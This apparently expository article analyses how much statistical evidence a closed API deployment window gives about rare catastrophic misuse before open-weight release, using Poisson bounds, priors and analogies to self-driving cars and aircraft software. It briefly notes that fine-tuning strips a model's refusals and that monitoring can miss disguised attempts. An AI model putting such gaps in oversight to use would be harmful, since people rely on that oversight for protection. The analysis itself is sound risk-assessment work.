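# Statistical power of API deployment to detect rare catastrophic misuse

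## Closed deployment before weight release, and what it is meant to show

Closed deployment before weight release means running an AI model first as a hosted service and publishing its weights only later, if at all. The model is usually a large language model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what it writes. In a hosted service, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and customers exchange text with the model through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software call the model. Once the weights are published, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and modify it.

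The closed deployment window is the period in which outsiders can use a model only as a hosted service. Some developers and policy writers hope this window will reveal whether people use the model to attempt mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon, while the provider can still act. Whether the window can reveal this depends on how long it lasts, how many people use the model and how rare the misuse is.

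### What a provider gives up with the weights

A provider that hosts a model can log every exchange, filter requests and answers, check who its customers are, ban accounts, and patch or withdraw the model. Little of this control remains once the weights are published, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Users can trivially switch off any filter that comes with the weights, and they can remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Nobody has a central view of what users do with the model.

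The paper compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month.

Hosting can also expose organised misuse. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The company argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI.

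Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, that open-weight models have "no undo button". Because nobody can reverse publication, the timing of evidence matters a great deal. Suppose a developer would withhold the weights if it learned that a group was using its model to work on a pathogen. If it learns this in the fourth month of a hosted service, it can ban the group and keep the weights. If it learns this four months after publication, the knowledge may still help the police, but the developer can't take back the group's copy or anyone else's.

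Waiting is therefore useful only if a finding that could plausibly emerge during the closed deployment would change the decision. In the meantime, outside researchers cannot study the model's internals, and customers who need to run the model themselves cannot use it. If a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model during the wait, withholding these weights protects very little.

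### The proposals

Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models and sells hosted fine-tuning, describes releasing a model in stages in its 2026 post *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. API access starts with a limited population and widens to general availability under monitoring. Hosted fine-tuning comes between ordinary use and open weights. Customers train the model on their own data, while the provider keeps the weights and can still monitor use and revoke access. The company may then publish the weights, but it does not treat this step as automatic.

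The early-access stage is meant to let defenders find and patch weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The monitored public stage is meant to let the company "assess misuse patterns that may appear once controls come off". The post concedes that each expansion of access also lets more people misuse the model.

At each step, the developer is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports". The post does not specify what that evidence would be. Its unanswered questions include what should justify a move to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision and what should pause the progression. It also gives no number of users or months. When Thinking Machines decided to publish its own Inkling models, it relied on internal evaluations, testing by four outside organisations and a study of versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and it compared the results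 with those of models that anyone could already download. This evidence all came from testing and did not include a record of how people used the model.

Casper and colleagues include staged deployment among five families of safeguards for open-weight models because it lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and revise its plans before full release. The problems they list under staged deployment concern splitting a model between the user's device and a server, locking it to particular hardware, or encrypting it. They leave out beta testing because, in their view, it raises no open technical problem related to open weights. Their definition of a technical safeguard as a technique that uses methods from machine-learning research partly explains this. But determining how large and how long a beta test must be before an absence of incidents is meaningful evidence of safety is also a technical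 problem, and it is pressing because a weight release cannot be undone.

They argue that a developer who offers hosted fine-tuning as a stage before releasing the weights will typically not want to restrict what customers train on, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Malicious users, they say, would then have little reason to disguise their data. That seems too optimistic for the most serious cases. A person planning mass murder has reason to hide from anyone who keeps logs and might call the police, whether or not a filter restricts the training data.

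Özcan and colleagues propose a "staged-release playbook" in which most models remain open, while those above a defined safety threshold go only to credentialed researchers, much as biomedical repositories such as UK Biobank control access to their data. They also warn that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". Taken literally, this warning is too strong, because an absence of incidents is some evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the models were used and how likely anyone was to notice an incident.

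### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-documented early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, or weights, came out in February 2019. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion in November. According to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI spaced out the releases to leave time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew.

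OpenAI published the weights of each smaller version while holding back the larger ones, so this was not a closed deployment window in the sense used here. It had no logs of what people did with the released models and had to look for misuse from outside. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the company's later paper on GPT-3, describes how staff monitored forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud. State-backed groups do not usually discuss their operations in the open, so OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts about them.

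OpenAI also gave four research institutions access to the unreleased full model. According to its August update, Cornell University studied how readily people believe generated disinformation, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could misuse the model. The University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether statistical methods can detect the output of fine-tuned versions. OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to publish the full model.

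When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Participants in a Cornell survey had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous version. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to publish. Middlebury researchers had shown that fine-tuned versions could produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. The GPT-3 paper reports significant discussion of misuse after GPT-2's first release, but fewer instances of experimentation and no successful deployments. It adds that the discussion rose and fell with press coverage. Threat analysts had seen no discernible change in the operations of state-backed groups.

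This is limited evidence about misuse. The partners mostly established what the model could do and how people reacted to it, not what anyone was doing with it. Monitoring forums could find people who discussed misuse, but it would have missed a competent spammer working quietly. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for use on its own, so generated text could circulate unidentified. In its November note, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. When it summarised the release in 2024, it left out this caveat and said that not observing significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full weights. A closed deployment period is meant to support the same inference, that a model is safe enough to publish if no significant misuse has been observed, with the advantage that the provider has logs.

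Nine months also gave others time to replicate GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he had reproduced the model and planned to release it in defiance of OpenAI.

### How long recent windows have lasted

The French company Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 through an API on 6 October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by the end of the month. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave the planned date as 27 October. The weights were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by 29 October, when *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported their release. The API-only period lasted 23 days, counted to the date of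 that report.

Mistral gave safety as part of its reason for withholding the weights at first. It said that until their release, security firms, vetted partners and public authorities would probe the model in real conditions, with lighter moderation and wider cyber capabilities than ordinary users had. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete. But Mistral was also still training the model, and it had announced at the start when the closed period would end.

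Mistral's release announcement says that the published model had three more weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) than the version preview users had tried. This raised its score on one test of coding in a terminal from 28% to 41%. Its refusal rate on malicious cyber requests also rose, from 95% to 97%. These changes complicate using the preview as evidence about misuse of the published model, because use of the earlier version is relevant only to the extent that a misuser would have found the two equally helpful.

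The interval at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has been far longer, with no sign that safety was the cause. Grok 3 had been available as a hosted model for about a year when Musk, asked whether its weights would be released, answered "Yes". LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), which reported the reply on 9 February, presented the plan as a move towards transparency and faster development, and mentioned no safety test that had to finish first. Such a delay can still produce useful evidence if someone was looking for misuse and is willing to report what they found.

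### Requests, attempts and attacks

Judging whether three weeks or a year is enough requires first deciding whether to count dangerous requests, serious attempts or attacks. A dangerous request is a message that asks for something the provider forbids. Students, novelists, safety testers and bored teenagers all send them, and a filter can count them automatically. A serious attempt is a real effort by a person or group to use the model for mass harm. It may consist of many messages that each look harmless, and recognising it requires someone to judge intent. An attack is harm carried out. People will probably notice an attack, but perhaps long afterwards and without learning which model, if any, the attackers used.

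Requests outnumber serious attempts, which in turn outnumber attacks. OpenAI reported the same pattern for GPT-2, with much discussion, some experimentation and no deployments. A provider that counts requests will have plenty of data within days, but it cannot estimate the number of serious attempts from them without knowing what fraction of the people asking are in earnest. If it counts attacks, it will almost certainly record zero in any practical period, whatever the danger. Serious attempts are the most useful of the three to count because they are close enough to the harm to matter and a hosted service has at least some chance of detecting them.

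Even a perfect count of misuse attempts would not measure uplift, which is how much the model increases a person's ability to cause harm compared with what they could do without it. Someone may try hard to misuse a model that doesn't help them. The extra risk from releasing the weights depends on how often people try, how much the model improves their chance of success, and how much damage a success would do. A period of closed deployment mainly provides evidence about how often people try.

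Suppose a hypothetical service has 10 million monthly users. Exposure is measured in user-months, each being one person using the service for one month. If the base rate is one serious attempt per 10 million user-months, an average of one attempt occurs each month, though some months will have two or three and some none. A 23-day window, like Mistral's, would cover about 7.6 million user-months and an average of about three quarters of one attempt.

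The power of a closed deployment window is the probability that the provider recognises at least one misuse attempt if attempts occur at a stated rate. A window without incidents never rules out misuse entirely, but it does give a zero-event bound, which is the highest rate still compatible with having observed no incidents. Someone then has to decide whether that rate would be tolerable.

A provider can do well on the first question and badly on the second. Suppose attempts on the invented service came once a year, or one per 120 million user-months. A window long enough to probably catch monthly attempts could easily miss these, and its record would then look the same as that of a model nobody had tried to misuse. One attempt a year might still be too many if a single success could kill thousands of people.

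## What a period without incidents proves

Suppose first that the provider of the invented service recognises every serious attempt immediately. No real provider can do this, but the assumption separates the effect of chance from the effect of poor monitoring. The service averages one attempt a month. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible number of rare events for a given average, so we can use it to calculate how often a month will pass without an attempt.

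### Power and the zero-event bound

The rate of attempts per user-month, multiplied by the exposure in user-months, is the average number of attempts in the window. The Poisson probability of no attempts at all is

exp(−rate × exposure)

where exp(−x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. Power is the probability of the opposite outcome, at least one attempt:

power = 1 − exp(−rate × exposure)

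The invented service averages one attempt a month, so the chance of no attempts in a month is exp(−1), or 37%, and the power is 63%. Over three months it averages three attempts, so the chance of none falls to 5% and the power rises to 95%. A 23-day window like Mistral's has a power of only 53%, even with perfect detection.

After a period without incidents, the provider can calculate the rate of attempts at which such a period would have only a 5% chance. Setting exp(−rate × exposure) equal to 0.05 gives rate × exposure = 2.996, so this rate, called the zero-event bound, is about 3 divided by the exposure. The invented service has 10 million users, so six months without incidents amount to 60 million user-months. The bound is then one attempt per 20 million user-months, which for this service is still one attempt every two months.

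The table applies both formulas to the invented service. The middle columns show power if attempts occur once a month, once a year or once a decade.

| Window | Once a month | Once a year | Once a decade | Zero-event bound after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 days | 53% | 6% | 0.6% | 4 attempts a month |
| 3 months | 95% | 22% | 2% | 1 a month |
| 6 months | 99.8% | 39% | 5% | 1 every 2 months |
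| 12 months | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 1 every 4 months |

Reaching 95% power against yearly attempts would take three years, and against one attempt a decade, thirty.

Medical researchers know the bound as the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983 in an article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a serious reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk. That is twelve times the old agent's risk, so the new agent could still be much more dangerous.

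Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. They recommended it for more than 30 patients. With fewer, the exact binomial bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n patients, is noticeably lower than 3/n. At millions of user-months the two are practically identical. Some authors split the 5% between the two ends of an interval, which raises the bound to about 3.7 divided by the exposure, so two published bounds are directly comparable only if they follow the same convention.

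### What the formulas assume

The formulas depend only on the overall average rate of incidents, so they hold even if a few hundred people account for nearly all the danger. They do require that users act independently and that the mix of users stays the same.

The independence assumption is harder to justify. A group may open several accounts, or people may imitate an attempt they hear about. Suppose attempts still average one a month but come in bursts of three, with one burst every three months on average. A three-month window then has a 37% chance of containing no attempts, so its power is 63% instead of 95%. Clustering makes a window without attempts more likely at any given average rate, so the simple formulas overstate how much such a window proves.

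The rate must also hold steady. If people need months to discover what a new model can do for them, the first three months will contain fewer attempts than the same amount of use later. An absence of incidents in those months would not show that attempts were going to rise.

### What 95% confidence does not mean

The bound after six months without incidents means that if the true rate were one attempt per 20 million user-months, a window this long would pass without an incident only 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound. If twenty providers each ran a three-month window on a service where attempts average one a month, on average one of them would see no attempts. That provider could truthfully report a 95% bound, but it couldn't tell from its own record that it had seen none by chance.

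A record without incidents fits a rate of zero best, but it is compatible with every rate up to the bound, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) show such an interval for a language model's answers to a single prompt in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They sampled answers at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At 0.7 they found no harmful answers, which left the lower limit at zero. They found four at 1.0 with the same model and prompt, so a bound calculated at 0.7 would have been a poor guide to the rate at 1.0.

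The bound also causes problems in further calculations. Someone estimating deaths might multiply an upper bound on attempts by an upper bound on the chance of success. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the product is more pessimistic than each bound's 5% error rate suggests.

In other cases a pessimistic input makes the answer too optimistic. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one child in 250,000. If the test's false-positive rate were 3/13,000, the pessimistic rule-of-three bound, the chance that she had the disorder would be just under 2%. With Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the rate, which was lower, the chance was about 5%.

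A provider planning to extend a silent window can make the same mistake and overestimate the extension's power to detect misuse. After six months, the "cautious" rate, which is an upper bound, is one attempt every two months. At that rate, another six months would have a 95% chance of containing an attempt. The true rate is probably lower, which would make the chance lower too.

### How far silence should shift the odds

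Whoever decides on publication usually has to distinguish a tolerable rate from an intolerable one. The likelihood ratio measures how well a silent window does this. It is the probability of silence under the higher rate divided by the probability of silence under the lower rate, which for Poisson events comes to

exp(−(higher rate − lower rate) × exposure)

Multiplying the earlier odds on the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds.

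If the invented service faces either one attempt a month or one every two months, the average over three months is 3 or 1.5 attempts, and silence is exp(−1.5), or 0.22, times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower. After three silent months, someone who had thought the two rates equally probable should put 18% on the higher one. If the choice is between one attempt a year and one every two years, the averages are 0.25 and 0.125, and the ratio is 0.88. The same three silent months then lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 47%. Silence is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because it is likely at both rates.

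In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examines evaluations in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk on a fixed testing budget. Evidence of safety and evidence of danger have separate ceilings. When testers run a fixed list of prompts, zero failures is the strongest evidence of safety they can get, so that result sets the safety ceiling. Reformatting or rescoring the results afterwards cannot raise it.

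The preprint's main example is a list of 520 prompts, the same number as in AdvBench, a widely used test. The preprint compares two failure rates, one twice the other, and measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. Kaur's table gives the size of each shift but not its direction, which the version below adds.

| Higher failure rate | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
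|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.78 bits towards the lower rate | 2.77 bits towards the lower rate |
| 1 in 200 | 1.88 bits towards the lower rate | 0.88 bits towards the lower rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.38 bits towards the lower rate | 0.63 bits towards the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 bits towards the lower rate | 0.96 bits towards the higher rate |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 bits towards the lower rate | 0.996 bits towards the higher rate |

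The numbers are correct apart from rounding. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a single failure is about 266 times as strong as evidence as a clean record. Kaur calculates that the two are equally strong at a rate of about 1 in 750, and that a clean record is stronger at higher rates.

The abstract describes a clean record above that rate as "outweighing a single reproduced failure". This is misleading for much of the range. Above about 1 in 375, one failure in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate, because more than one failure would be expected at the higher rate. At 1 in 100, where Kaur credits the clean record with 1.4 times the evidence of a failure, both results favour the lower rate. A clean record outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. Kaur does mention the reversal in the body of the preprint and in a figure caption.

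The result is easier to apply to deployment when stated in average counts. If one possible rate is twice the other, seeing one event is stronger evidence for the higher rate than seeing none is for the lower rate, as long as the higher rate predicts fewer than about 0.7 events in the whole test. Once the higher rate predicts more than about 1.4, a single event favours the lower rate. On the invented service, monthly attempts would produce an average of three in three months, so recognising only one would be mild evidence for the lower rate. If the question is whether attempts occur once a year or once every two years, one attempt in three months shifts the odds by 0.82 bits towards the higher rate, while seeing none shifts them by only 0.18 bits towards the lower rate.

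Kaur also considers whether the model can produce a harmful output at all. One reproduced example almost settles that it can, unless the example is a false alarm. Kaur's claim that a clean record provides almost no evidence on this question, however many trials there were, is too strong. If a capable model produced the output on average once in 1,000 trials, the probability of 5,000 clean trials would be below 1%. The claim holds only when the number of trials is small compared with the average number needed to produce the output once.

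A better test can also provide more evidence without being longer. In Kaur's illustration, a skilled campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe, as much as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence. A hosted service cannot choose who tries to misuse it, so it has to wait for such attempts.

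Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group, and the preprint favors skilled attack campaigns over fixed lists, which suits the work security companies sell. This does not affect the algebra. A more important limitation for deployment is that testers selected the prompts used as trials. A failure rate per test prompt therefore doesn't measure how many attempts real people make per user-month. Kaur acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that a clean result on one set of inputs places no limit on harm from another set without an assumption connecting the two.

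### The chance that silence continues

The decision to publish depends on future incidents, so it would help to know the probability that a period without incidents will be followed by another. A Bayesian calculation gives this probability, unlike the zero-event bound or a comparison of two rates. It requires a prior, which is a distribution of belief over all possible incident rates before observation begins.

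Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls. Their simplest case is a flat prior, which gives equal weight to equal ranges of the rate. After N units of exposure without a failure, the updated belief in each rate is proportional to exp(−rate × N), the probability that this rate would have produced the silence. Averaging the chance of further silence over all rates, weighted by this belief, gives the probability that the next M units will also be silent:

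N / (N + M)

When M equals N, the probability is one half. So after six months without an incident on the invented service, there is a 50% chance that the next six months, with the same number of users, will also pass without one.

The flat prior is pessimistic because it puts most of its weight on high rates. A common alternative is the Jeffreys prior, which for a Poisson rate gives weight in proportion to 1/√rate. Statisticians favour it because it leads to the same conclusions whether they express the problem as attempts per month or as months per attempt. Littlewood and Strigini's general formula for a family of priors with two parameters, a and b, is

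((b + N) / (b + N + M))^a

Loosely, using the prior is like having already seen a failures in an exposure of b. The flat prior has a = 1 and b = 0, and the Jeffreys prior has a = ½ and b = 0. After a period without failures, the Jeffreys prior gives a probability of √½, or 71%, that a further period of equal exposure will also have none.

The difference between 50% and 71% matters less than the probability over longer periods, because published weights remain in circulation for years. If use continued at the same scale and the same rate for five years after six months without an attempt, the probability of no attempt in those five years would be 9% under the flat prior and 30% under the Jeffreys prior. Under either prior, at least one serious attempt is more likely than not.

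For someone who holds the flat prior, a period without incidents means there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the zero-event bound of 3 divided by the exposure. Under the Jeffreys prior, the 95% limit is 1.9 divided by the exposure. Winkler and colleagues found the same sensitivity to the prior in the contrast-agent example, where priors that statisticians regard as uninformative gave upper limits ranging from 1.8% to arbitrarily close to zero. Such priors give nearly the same answer when there are many events, but when there are none, the choice of prior is a substantial part of the result, so the analysis can't be called objective.

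### When prior knowledge can do the work

Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should include what they already know when estimating a risk. In the contrast-agent example, their prior for the new agent's risk has a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and gives a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the mean falls to 0.022% and the 95% upper limit to 0.11%, far below the 1.8% limit from the rule of three.

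The curve they fitted to that prior puts about two thirds of its probability on a risk below one in a million, although the known agent's risk is 1,500 in a million. A doctor who accepted the two stated figures might well reject that implication. The prior still looks modest because, in their terms, it is equivalent to only 28 patients, so it makes sense to check what a prior implies about very low risks before crediting the data with the conclusion.

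Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure and has passed a 1,000-hour test. They look for priors that would justify accepting the program. Before the test, one such prior already gives it a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, and another gives it 49.9%, so the test adds almost nothing to the tester's confidence.

This is reasonable if the initial belief rests on good evidence. For example, a new model might be only slightly better than one whose weights have circulated for two years, during which people looked seriously for misuse and found none. That record covers much more exposure than any closed deployment could, so it should count for more than three months without an incident.

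A record of harmless releases is less reassuring when the new model is substantially different. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier cases and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of success next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five harmless releases, the chance that the sixth is harmless would be six in seven. Even this assumes that the sixth is similar to the other five. Littlewood and Strigini say there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and the same is true of AI models. The first model to give a novice real help with a biological weapon differs from its predecessors in the respect that matters, so their good record is weak grounds for a confident prior that it is harmless.

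### Cars and aircraft software

The same arithmetic applies to testing self-driving cars. In *Driving to safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far these cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse. This follows from the zero-event bound, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

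Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes even more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. The paper criticizes this estimate, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism does not apply to the 275 million miles, which come from a binomial calculation that assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

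In a mailing-list reply, Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard proposed counting crashes instead of deaths (Bishop, 2016). Crashes are so much more common that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars each driving 10,000 miles in a year. His argument assumes a stable connection between crashes and deaths, since seat belts and airbags will stop most crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. Nobody has established such a connection between dangerous requests and serious attempts, so counting requests can't yet replace counting attempts.

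Aircraft software has to meet stricter safety targets than cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Using the same exponential formula as for the power of a window, they calculated that one copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before failing. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

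A hosted AI service can accumulate exposure faster than an aircraft test program, because all its users add exposure at the same time, while aircraft engineers rarely have more than ten copies to test. With 100 million monthly users instead of 10 million, reaching 95% power to detect a rate of one attempt per 120 million user-months would take under four months instead of three years, provided that the additional users included the same proportion of misusers.

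Seeing one failure does not resolve the uncertainty either. Butler and Finelli examine a test that ends at the first failure and has a 5% chance of rejecting a good system. This test accepts a system ten times worse more than half the time. Waiting for a third failure cuts the chance of accepting the worse system to about 2%. But if each failure is an attempt to kill many people, waiting for the third is not an acceptable way to improve the estimate.

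Repairing faults as they appear doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control program whose developers corrected each fault they found. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long run without failure. By the same reasoning, a provider that retrains its model during a closed deployment, as Mistral did, cannot simply add the earlier user-months to the later ones.

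Butler and Finelli conclude that testing cannot establish failure rates this low, and that developers must either accept less demanding targets or stop claiming to have measured them. Regulators have done some of both. The civil aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical requirement for software errors, because no available method could verify one with enough confidence. British nuclear guidance of the time did not let operators assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. Plants that needed greater safety had to get it from separate protective systems, an option an AI provider has only while it hosts the model.

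## Usage volume and the rarity of the misuse

Aircraft engineers measure exposure in flying hours, but the provider of a hosted model could count messages, accounts, people or months. Depending on that choice, the same period with no observed misuse can look like overwhelming evidence that misuse is rare or hardly any. Messages give the largest total. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion of them a day, according to the United Nations University summary *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If each message were an independent chance of misuse, 29 hours at that volume with no observed misuse would put the zero-event bound at one per billion messages.

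### Why a message is not a trial

The formulas for power and the zero-event bound assume independent trials, but messages from one user are not independent. Someone planning an attack may send hundreds of messages about it, while someone with no such plan will send none, however much they use the API. Once a provider has seen a few messages from a user with no such plan, the next hundred add very little information about how rare the misuse is.

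Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of messages per user and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two messages from the same user. The effective sample size is the total number of messages divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent messages that would give an equally precise estimate. If 1,000 users each send 500 messages, the total is 500,000.

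| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 83,500 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 9,800 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 1,000 |

As the same users send more messages, the effective sample size approaches the number of users divided by ρ, the correlation between messages from the same user. If ρ is 0.5, a million messages from each of 1,000 users are equivalent to at most 2,000 independent messages.

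For rare misuse, ρ is roughly the share of a misuser's messages that belong to the attempt. If half of them do, a message drawn from that user has an even chance of belonging to the attempt, while a message from a different user has almost no chance, so ρ is about 0.5.

Suppose a misuser of the invented service sends 500 messages in a month, half of them about the attempt. If there is one attempt a month on average, the service receives an average of 250 such messages a month. An analyst who treated these messages as independent would put the chance of a month with none at exp(−250), which is effectively zero. The actual chance is exp(−1), or about 37%, because the messages arrive in groups of 250, one group per attempt.

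The same correction reduces the effective size of ChatGPT's traffic. UNU reports over 700 million weekly users for July 2025, so each sent an average of about 25 messages a week. At that rate, users send a billion messages in less than ten hours, and those messages amount to about 9 million user-months. If attempts were as common as on the invented service, there would be a 40% chance that a billion messages contained none.

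Message totals also grow when the number of people does not. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. This may give each person a few more chances to discover a harmful use, but it hardly changes how many people want to commit mass murder.

### People, groups and accounts

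The trial is therefore a person or group using the service over a period, and the event to count is the start of a serious attempt, so an attempt that lasts half a year counts once. A provider also needs a threshold that separates a serious attempt from casual curiosity. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) counts people who would put at least a month of effort in a given year into making a virus as a weapon. A similar threshold would work here.

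Accounts do not correspond reliably to people. One person can open several, and a company's single API account can carry requests from thousands of its customers. Attackers also steal access. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who stole a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider counting accounts would have attributed that activity to a legitimate customer.

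An attempt may also involve more than one provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Each provider might then see too little of the attempt to recognise it. If they all recognised it, adding up their reports would count one attempt several times.

Even counting by user-month assumes that any user may begin an attempt in any month at the same small rate. That fits people who become radicalised while they are customers. But suppose one user in 10 million joins intending misuse and attempts it in the first month. If the hypothetical service keeps the same 10 million users all year, the expected number of attempts is one in January and zero afterwards. The service's power stays at 63% from the first month to the twelfth, although the usual formula gives over 99.9% for twelve months.

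Real attempts probably come from both kinds of people. If so, new users provide more evidence than existing ones, and a provider should publish the number of distinct users alongside total user-months.

### How quickly exposure builds up

ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. OpenAI later claimed over 1 billion active users across all its products, including its programming model Codex, as CTV News reported. A service with 900 million users accumulates 30 million user-months in one day, while the hypothetical service takes three months.

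These figures are company totals, but a weight release concerns one model. ChatGPT use, for example, counts as exposure for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b only if ChatGPT's users were talking to that model. Download counts can't replace usage figures, because a single download may serve nobody or a whole company, and it happens after the release decision that the evidence was supposed to inform. A laboratory that offers its preview only through an API may not know how many people are behind the requests.

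The mix of users also differs between services. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together account for nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, and computer programming for a relatively small share. A preview aimed at software developers would attract a different mix. A rate of misuse per user-month measured on one service may therefore be too high or too low for the other.

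A new service also rarely starts at full size. If the hypothetical service grew steadily from zero to 10 million users over six months, it would accumulate 30 million user-months in that time, while a service that opened with all 10 million users would need three months. In general, once steady growth is complete, a service is behind one that opened at full size by half the length of the growth period. If growth took a year, the service would reach 30 million user-months after about eight and a half months.

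Growth in usage during the window reduces power most when the window is short. If the service grew steadily from zero to 10 million users over a 23-day window, its power to detect monthly attempts would be 31%, compared with 53% if it had 10 million users throughout.

Staged access has the same effect. In the plan Thinking Machines describes, a model goes first to a limited population. Two months with 100,000 users would add 200,000 user-months, which the full service accumulates in about 15 hours. Such a stage may be useful for other reasons, but it should hardly count towards a window meant to detect rare attempts. An established provider has an advantage because it can switch its existing customers to the new model in a day.

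### Why a ban count is not a base rate

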